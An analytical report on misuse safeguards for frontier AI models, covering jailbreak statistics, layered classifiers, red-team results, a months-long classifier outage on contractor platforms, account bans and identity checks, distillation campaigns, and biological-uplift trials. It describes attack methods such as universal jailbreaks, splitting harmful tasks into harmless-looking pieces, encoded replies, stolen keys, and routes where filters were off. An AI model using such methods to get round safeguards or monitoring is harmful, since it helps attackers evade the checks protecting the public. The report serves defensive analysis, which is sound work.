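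For instance, suppose a novice needs 50 answers and can use three a day, and so needs a working jailbreak on 17 days. At Anthropic's estimated rate, getting those 17 days would take about three to six months. But if the novice could use all 50 answers at once, the wait might be less than two weeks. Anthropic's estimate could therefore mean a large or small reduction in risk, depending on an untested assumption about how attackers work.

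Anthropic didn't make such a calculation in the report. The company published another risk report in August. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, that report treats biological and chemical weapons less formally than misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Other developers' risk modelling may be less developed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4% for risk modelling because the company had not defined a method and had only implicitly prioritised severe harms.

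A developer that did fill in the model would also have to make sure that the safeguards it tested were the ones protecting real users. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a claim that safeguards will stay in place, supported by the developer's commitments and by how unlikely an outsider is to remove them. The Next Web reported on contractor platforms where the classifiers weren't running, even though no outsider had removed them. The classifiers therefore added nothing to the effort needed to evade safeguards on those platforms, regardless of what the red team had measured elsewhere.

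## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up

Developers can tolerate gaps in one safeguard if another catches what gets through. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image the psychologist James Reason used to explain accidents. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through the stack only where the holes line up, so the stack's protection depends on how often they do.

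### Barriers with the same blind spot

Suppose a harmful request has to get past an input classifier, the model's refusal training and an output classifier, and each of them misses 5% of such requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is 1 request in 8,000. But if the same 5% of requests fool all three barriers, 1 request in 20 gets through, and the developer might as well have built only one barrier.

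A general rule covers both cases:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Testing each barrier separately doesn't measure the conditional probabilities in this formula, and a small overlap in what the barriers miss can greatly change the result. Suppose 1% of harmful requests take a form that none of the barriers can recognise, while misses on the rest are independent. Each barrier still misses 5% overall, but together they now miss about 1%, 80 times the figure for full independence. Attackers also have a strong incentive to look for requests that fall in that 1%.

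An automated test of Anthropic's first classifiers gives one of these conditional chances. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that the model had failed to refuse. That 5% is the right number to multiply by, but only for attacks like those in the test.

Safeguards can share blind spots because of how a developer builds them. Sharma and colleagues trained their input and output classifiers on artificial examples generated from the same written rules, so a dangerous topic missing from the rules could slip past both. They did cover one known blind spot by training the input classifier to block attempts to set up a secret code, since an output classifier can't recognise a harmful reply written in one.

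In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full account of its jailbreak tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend independent input and output filters, along with monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal signals. They compare this to designing a plane that can land after one engine fails. A second engine helps if a part breaks in the first, but not if someone contaminates the fuel for both, and an attacker may likewise find one method that defeats several safeguards.

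The miss rates of two classifiers don't multiply when both must flag a reply to block it. This happens when a developer, to save money, has a cheap classifier screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. If each independently misses 5% of harmful replies, 9.75% get out, compared with 0.25% if each classifier checked everything and could block on its own. Developers can reduce the total by making the cheap classifier very sensitive, because its false alarms only use extra computing time. If it missed 0.1%, about 5.1% of harmful replies would get out.

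### Needing ten answers instead of one

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who needs many answers. Suppose a weapons project requires ten detailed answers, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so a safeguard that fails 60% of the time would still stop more than 99% of such projects.

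With a universal jailbreak, the chances of success on each question are no longer independent, because a method that works on one question will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, where a method unlocks either all ten answers or none, the chance of getting all ten is 60%, about a hundred times higher than if the chances were independent. This is why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones.

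Attackers who can recognise a good answer can also improve their odds by trying again. With three independent attempts at each question, the chance of getting any given answer rises to 93.6%, and the chance of getting all ten to 52%.

In Anthropic's public chemical weapons challenge, 339 people got past the first question and four got past all eight, which is equivalent to a 53% pass rate on each of the remaining seven. Some of the others probably lost interest, so the true difficulty may have been lower. But anyone who reached the seventh question was likely to be unusually good at this, and such people are the ones who matter if attackers are determined.

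### Red-team results from 2025 to 2026

In a test published in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The invitations went through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

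Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail the model would give without safeguards. When the team required a level of detail similar to the model's without safeguards, nobody got more than six. One participant appeared to have succeeded, but the team traced this to an error in the software around the classifier, which let people receive up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the classifier had flagged a reply.

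The prototype also refused many harmless requests. The team then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on Claude's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points over the model without classifiers and added 23.7% to computing costs. In the paper, the team tested this version with automated attacks rather than with the 405 people, so the strongest evidence of robustness came from the less practical prototype.

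In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor to its original classifiers. Further testing had shown that attackers could disguise or break up harmful material so that neither the request nor the reply looked dangerous alone. The original classifiers could miss these attacks because each checked only one side of the conversation. A new classifier that checked both sides together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but cost 50% more to run.

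To reduce computing costs, Anthropic added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, where the probe and the new classifier evaluate them together. Anthropic found that the two caught different attacks, which is necessary for the protection from each layer to multiply. The system added about 1% to computing costs. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

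In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against this line of defence, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is a strong result, but it does not rule out universal jailbreaks that a patient team could find. If testers discovered them at a steady rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of more than about one per 570 hours, which is roughly five weeks of full-time work for three people.

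Other testers have had more success against company safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their automated system improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

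In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz was struck by how much better the UK institute was at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what attackers could do. If he is right, a quiet month in the bounty programme is little evidence of what a skilled and well-funded group could find.

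### How long a jailbreak takes, and what it costs

The time experts need to get past a model's safeguards varies widely between companies, subjects and generations of models. Davies said in December 2025 that his team at the UK institute needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. He reported a rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, but this was partly because the team already knew a public attack that worked on the older model.

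Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. If this pattern holds, a developer can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

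In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues combined 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
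|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About three-quarters of the experts' attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and nearly half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise mostly made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so a beginner would also have to pay to build one or find somebody else's.

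Finding no successes in 1,000 random attacks does not rule out a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate about 300,000 jailbreaks would work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are among the most powerful. They showed only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist recycled public methods, which are probably what most unskilled attackers would try.

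Improving safeguards in one domain doesn't necessarily improve them in another. Expert-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

One company's safeguards do not add to another's, because an attacker needs to get past the safeguards of only one company whose model is good enough for the job.

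### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

An attacker who gets past every barrier may still get a poor answer. Anthropic tested this with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. Some jailbreaks cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%, where guessing would score about 25%.

Even a much smaller loss could ruin a long project. Suppose each of ten instructions independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 60%. If a jailbreak lowers the figure for each instruction to 80%, the chance falls to 11%. Filters can therefore be useful even when attackers get past them, if the only disguises that work also make the model less accurate.

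Some jailbreaks made the model's answers much worse than others did. Anthropic called this variation concerning because attackers can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage. In the company's limited testing, most jailbreaks seemed to make answers worse, but the UK institute's universal jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Both findings could be true if skilled testers who keep refining a jailbreak eventually recover most of the model's ability.

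The usefulness of an extracted answer is also hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues used an automated grader that compared each answer with a checklist of expected phrases and topics written by a language model. Such a grader can detect vague answers, but it is worse at detecting a fatal mistake in the procedure when an answer is detailed and uses the right terms, so it may overstate what an attacker has gained. It could also give a low score to a correct answer that uses an unexpected method.

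### Finding jailbreaks and fixing them

The arithmetic so far is based on every planned layer running. In October 2024, Anthropic announced plans for four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and rapid repair of newly discovered jailbreaks. These layers depended on one another, since monitoring was one of the two ways Anthropic expected to discover jailbreaks to repair and would also supply data for updating the classifiers.

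By February 2026, Anthropic had given monitoring a lower priority and was learning about jailbreaks from its bounty programme and outside red teams. This works for jailbreaks that somebody wants to report, but the repair team might never learn of a method that an attacker has found and kept secret. Cutting back monitoring therefore weakened the repair layer too.

Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak against its classifiers. It had fixed all but the most recent of the private jailbreaks it had learned of, though more slowly than it had hoped. Repair time has a large effect on how often a model is exposed. If discoveries happen at random, on average once every G days, and each repair takes T days, the share of days with at least one unrepaired jailbreak is

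1 − e^(−T/G)

If testers discover one jailbreak every 60 days on average, the model is exposed 15% of the time when repairs take 10 days and 63% of the time when they take 60. These invented figures concern jailbreaks known only to testers, which an attacker would still have to discover. They don't contradict Anthropic's expectation that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten, but they show that there would be little margin for staying within that limit if testers' methods leaked.

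Anthropic later had reason to value monitoring more highly. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to look for patterns across requests. It had already caught several attacks only by looking for such patterns, including cases where somebody used a stolen account or access key against its owner. Patterns over time are a different kind of evidence from the text of one conversation, so monitoring is less likely to miss the same attacks as the classifiers. Account bans rely on the same sort of evidence.

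### Eleven months without the filters

According to The Next Web, a single software flag meant for internal use turned off the biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The flag disabled both blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Blocking and review were nominally separate layers, but the same setting disabled both while contractors had 133 million exchanges with the models.

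Anthropic's February report describes regular tests for this kind of fault, in which the company sent identical prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to make sure the classifiers blocked the same material on each. But the company had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk.

The February report had also said that if Anthropic's output classifiers stopped working and the model answered harmful questions, the company would treat that period as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak available, but worse. By that standard, roughly 50,000 people had access to something worse than a universal jailbreak every day for eleven months. They also did not need to disguise their questions, so the answers would not have lost any accuracy.

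After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors' red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

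The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about an attacker who took a job as a red-teamer. Anthropic conceded that its vendors would probably have hired one. The attacker's questions would have looked like assigned work. If the random sample came from the 378 contractor transcripts, each transcript had about an 8% chance of being included. If ten of them were the attacker's, there would have been a 57% chance that the sample included at least one, and the reader would still have had to recognise that it wasn't part of the job.

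This episode gives some support to the realistic-attacker view, because tens of thousands of people had open access and nobody is known to have abused it. But if would-be attackers are very rare, we would expect no abuse with or without filters. Righetti's scenario with AI implies that roughly 220 million people would make about 0.19 attempts a year to start an epidemic. At that rate, the chance of an attempt among 50,000 people in eleven months is about 1 in 25,000. The contractors also had no obvious way of knowing that the filters were off. An attacker who did know could have applied for the work deliberately, and the average rate would not apply to that case.

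Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a weapons project would need help over weeks. Its reassurances about brief jailbreaks and timely repairs also depend on the assumption that attackers need prolonged help, so they could all fail together, just as layered safeguards can. Mowshowitz thinks a short conversation might be enough, because someone stuck on one problem could benefit greatly from a single good answer.

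The company raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from known chemical and biological weapons, from very low in the original report to low. It also said that the discovery made other, similar problems seem more likely. One had already occurred on the same platforms, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed that route the day it found out.

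Gaps like these can matter more than the quality of the filters. Suppose three independent barriers together miss 0.0125% of harmful requests, but 1 harmful request in 1,000 takes a route where none of them is running. The overall miss rate is then about 0.11%, nine times as high, and better filters would barely reduce it. Attackers who know about the route will all take it. Mowshowitz wrote that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, not a jailbreak.

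Red teams that attack only the main product won't find other routes to the model. Someone has to list every way of reaching the model and send test requests through each. Outsiders might notice a route the company has overlooked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report, but had not done so.

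## Banning accounts and identifying users

A classifier that blocks a dangerous request doesn't stop the user from sending another. Account-level enforcement acts against the user instead, using evidence from all their requests. Its strongest measures are banning the user and reporting them to the police.

### From a flagged request to a ban

The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case logs every request its classifiers block. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. When the logged incidents are serious enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also checks identities through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, so a banned user will struggle to open a new account and may attract suspicion by trying.

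According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access or using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

Identity checks can also give a user more access. In February 2026 OpenAI started a programme for people who defend computer systems, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues that the risk from a hacking skill depends on the user as well as the model. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals, and those who also prove they work in cyber defence can ask for a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called this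 a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved defenders can get help with analysing malware, but safeguards still block everyone from using the models to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. Members who use the most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing, because an attacker might find it easier to steal a vetted account than to apply for one.

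### What bans do to retries

The worst-case view relies on attackers being able to retry, and bans force them to use more accounts to do so. Suppose each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An account then lasts about 20 attempts, so its chance of succeeding before the ban is about 20 × 0.01%, or 1 in 500. The attacker still needs 10,000 attempts on average, but must spread them over 500 accounts.

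The size of this obstacle depends on how much time or money it takes to get an account. The table uses invented figures of four hours for a lone novice to set up each account, with a new phone number, email address and payment card, and $5 per account for a group buying in bulk.

| Chance that a failure brings a ban | Attempts per account | Accounts needed, on average | Cost to the novice | Cost to the group |
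|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 909 | 11 | 44 hours | $55 |
| 1% | 99 | 101 | 400 hours | $500 |
| 5% | 20 | 501 | 2,000 hours | $2,500 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,001 | 8,000 hours | $10,000 |

At a 5% chance of a ban, the novice would need about a year of full-time work, while the group pays less than it might spend on laboratory equipment. But the novice could buy accounts too, and Clymer and colleagues' novices have up to $30,000, which would cover even the bottom row. Bans therefore protect against such a person only if bought accounts are hard to find or expensive, and identity checks could make them so.

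A developer can also make attacks harder by recognising accounts that belong to the same person. Someone with 20,000 separate accounts could expect about 40 successes at the 5% rate. If the developer removed accounts in linked groups of 100, the same attacker would in effect have 200 accounts and a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bans do much less against attackers who use a published jailbreak or who have perfected a method on a downloaded model before trying it on a hosted one. If the first attempt works, they need only one account to get started.

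### Testing bans separately

Bans are awkward to include in an ordinary red-team test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose two tests. In the main one, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them each time it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty gives testers a reason to avoid attracting attention.

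A different red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Since the developer can't ask testers to break the law, experts may have to estimate how long illegal methods would take. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of checks, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

Suppose a tester spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak and would have had 12 accounts banned in the process. If a new account takes five hours to get, the developer records 100 hours and enters that figure in the uplift model as the time needed to evade safeguards.

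Measuring the penalty for a ban in hours suits people who open their own accounts better than people who buy them. The price of a bought account can also change while the checks stay the same, so a single test may go out of date. On the other hand, the penalty makes the risk estimate more cautious because it treats every ban as a delay, when a report to the police might end the project altogether.

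### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

An account's history is most useful when no single request looks dangerous. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as an honest applicant might.

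The team built a test of this problem, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A stateful defence is one that takes a user's earlier requests into account. The imagined attacker has two models: a weak one that runs on the attacker's own computer and refuses nothing, and a strong one with safeguards. The weak model breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model puts the answers together. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as

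Δ = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. This measures marginal uplift over a downloadable model, but it counts correct test answers rather than the chance of causing harm.

To measure it, the team needed questions that a weak model can't answer and that a safe model refuses to answer. They had a language model rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, and of those, the 1,227 that Claude models refused. They then dropped any that weak models usually got right, which left 50 questions about biology and some about cybersecurity.

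The table gives the percentage of the biology questions that attackers got right on four of the seven strong models.

| Model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Task split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the task helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question but answered 48% of the pieces. Against models with weaker safeguards, an ordinary jailbreak worked at least as well as splitting.

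The uplift is smaller than these percentages, because the weak model could guess. If guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points. It would also be smaller on a typical harmful task, since the team chose questions that weak models fail. A better downloadable model would reduce the uplift further by raising the baseline. And a set of 50 multiple-choice questions, with answers that other models had agreed on, is very different from a laboratory project in which the attacker has to notice and correct mistakes.

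Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacker. They scored detectors by the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard safety classifier that was given one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of a split task. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

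Tracking the user helped further. A simple version reads only a user's most recent requests, so an attacker can push the suspicious ones out of view by adding enough harmless ones. The team's other version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and has a language model decide whether the user is harmful. Judging users instead of single requests raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one.

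An attacker could still hide among harmless requests, which made the detectors flag more innocent users. The defence also only works if every request can be traced to one user, and the team noted that an attacker may try to evade it by switching accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

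OpenAI's vice president for global policy described what had happened in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the attacker's account, and human reviewers considered banning it and reporting it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the police had named her, as AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) confirms.

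OpenAI detected the misuse, reviewed it and banned the account, but the attacker could still use ChatGPT. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users. She also wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for reporting people more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

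British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police, that managers refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested these allegations. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised for not alerting the police. In related suits by victims and their families, OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

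Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether ChatGPT gave the attacker any uplift, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations and their content has never become public. For the ban to work, OpenAI had to recognise one person, with no organisation behind her, when she used another account. If the province is right, a report to the police might have prevented the attack, but the police would have had to act on it months beforehand.

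### Buying accounts by the thousand

An organised group can replace the accounts it loses to bans, as companies that copy other companies' models have shown. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

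Anthropic, which competes with these companies, made the attributions itself. It based them on network addresses and other account data, and industry partners corroborated some of them.

In a larger case, described in the September threat report, Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it says used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. Bans have the most effect when they remove linked accounts together in this way.

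Filters sometimes worked when bans had not. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, rotated through 273 accounts to copy one Claude model. When it tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic observed Zhipu's staff switching to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

These campaigns are strong evidence that a group can get thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence about how well a company would detect a weapons project. Copying a model takes hundreds of thousands of similar requests, often from accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing, so it leaves far more of a pattern than someone who needs 50 answers would.

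### When an account doesn't identify a person

Anthropic blocks users in countries such as China and Russia, but many get round the block by sending their traffic through servers elsewhere. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in blocked regions access to Claude, and partners helped take down its relay networks. The operator was back within days, a negligible delay for a biology project that lasts months. Within weeks, it was working from ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

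Resellers also let many people share one account, so the account doesn't identify a person. One account in the September report relayed traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A detector that analyzes their combined history may miss one dangerous customer or flag all of them for what one did.

When an attacker uses a stolen access key, the account's history is the victim's. Anthropic describes an attacker who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them and blending in with the owners' normal traffic. Banning an account then cuts off a legitimate customer, while the attacker moves on to the next key. Strict identity checks at sign-up don't solve this. The same report describes criminals who got past checks at other companies by luring people to copies of the verification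 page and taking over their sessions after they had verified their identity.

Some customers pay for a service with zero data retention, which keeps no record of their conversations and leaves a developer with little history to examine. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for security reasons, even for business customers. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocked requests to models with this requirement from any account that had turned retention off.

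Customers objected to the data retention rule, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company replaced it. Under the new system, the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software still monitors the data for misuse, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that the software sends anything it flags to the customer, because regulated businesses wanted their own staff to review it. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

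This should work well when the attacker is a rogue employee or a thief with the firm's key, since the employer wants to know. It would work much less well if the customer were a reseller or a front for the attacker, because the warning would go to the people it was about. OpenAI is more restrictive with its permissive cybersecurity models and may limit zero data retention and access through other companies' platforms for them.

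A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model, which has no accounts to ban. If the best open-weight model is nearly as good as the hosted one, even a perfectly enforced ban achieves little.

### Privacy, mistakes and excluded researchers

Watching users over time means keeping and analysing what they write, including medical questions and business secrets. Nearly all of these users are harmless. Storing the data under the customer's control partly solves the privacy problem for businesses, but it doesn't help an individual who uses a chatbot at home.

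Mistakes are hard to avoid because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning serious harm, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. This detector is much better than any in Brown and colleagues' study. It would flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous.

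Banning all of them would be unfair, and reporting them all would swamp the police. Reviewing them is feasible, since at ten minutes each the cases would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year. This is a good reason to make penalties gradual and require more evidence for each harsher one. A mistaken report can bring armed officers to someone's door, which is much worse than losing a few days' use to a mistaken suspension. OpenAI gave the distress of police visits as a reason for avoiding over-enforcement, according to Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*.

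The families in Tumbler Ridge might reply that a frightening visit is much less harmful than eight deaths. The choice depends on how many harmless people OpenAI would have to report for each attacker it caught, a figure it has not published. By changing its criteria, the company has accepted more mistaken reports in order to miss fewer attackers.

Rules based on location also harm researchers by excluding them because of where they work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not claim that the researchers whose cases it published meant any harm.

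Anthropic argues that classifiers can't reliably judge intent, so the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This could be an improvement for recognised experts, who would otherwise face a filter that blocks everyone. Students, independent researchers and people at little-known institutions may find it harder to qualify. OpenAI says it wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and plans to rely on objective criteria and automated checks. Such checks are good at establishing who someone is, but intent is harder to establish.

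Vetting can also admit the wrong person. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked at an army laboratory and would probably have passed any professional check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a similar programme for businesses, acknowledges that extra identification won't prevent all misuse. But an approved user has given a name, which investigators could use as a starting point.

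## What attackers have gained so far

Keeping a dangerous person away from a model prevents harm only if the model would have helped them. Researchers have tested how much AI helps by giving volunteers part of an attacker's work, with AI for some and not for others. Developers have also published cases of real misuse they caught. Nearly all the evidence on biological weapons comes from trials, while most of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from attacks on real victims.

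### Planning a weapon on paper

In 2023, RAND compared biological attack plans made by people who had a chatbot and people who had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference. Models have improved a great deal since then, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out, and later trials have given different results.

To test its Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

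| Group | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was close enough to 2.8 times that the company couldn't rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

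The margin was thin for such small groups. Anthropic gave the control group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true average were 20%, the same score for Opus 4 would be 3.15 times as high, above the limit. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times the control group's score, because with that group at 25%, even perfect plans would score only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been impossible to reach if it means the gap between the two scores.

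Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a single such failure can ruin a project, so a score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success.

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in 2026, it asked biologists with doctorates, none of them weapons specialists, to write a protocol for recreating a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal mistakes, and the ten who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two fatal mistakes.

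The difference between 6.6 and 4.3 may matter more than it appears to. If the 18 points were independent and equally difficult, the chance that a protocol with an average of m fatal mistakes has none at all would be

(1 − m/18)^18

This gives about 1 in 3,700 for Opus 4.6 and 1 in 140 for Mythos Preview. At 1.8 mistakes, the average that Anthropic would consider notable, it gives 15%. A steady fall in the average could therefore cause a sudden increase in usable protocols. These figures are illustrative, since some people make many more mistakes than others and an attacker could correct some mistakes after a failed experiment. The averages are also noisy. People using Opus 4.5 made an average of 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than people using its successor, though they could spread the same 16 hours of work over four days instead of three.

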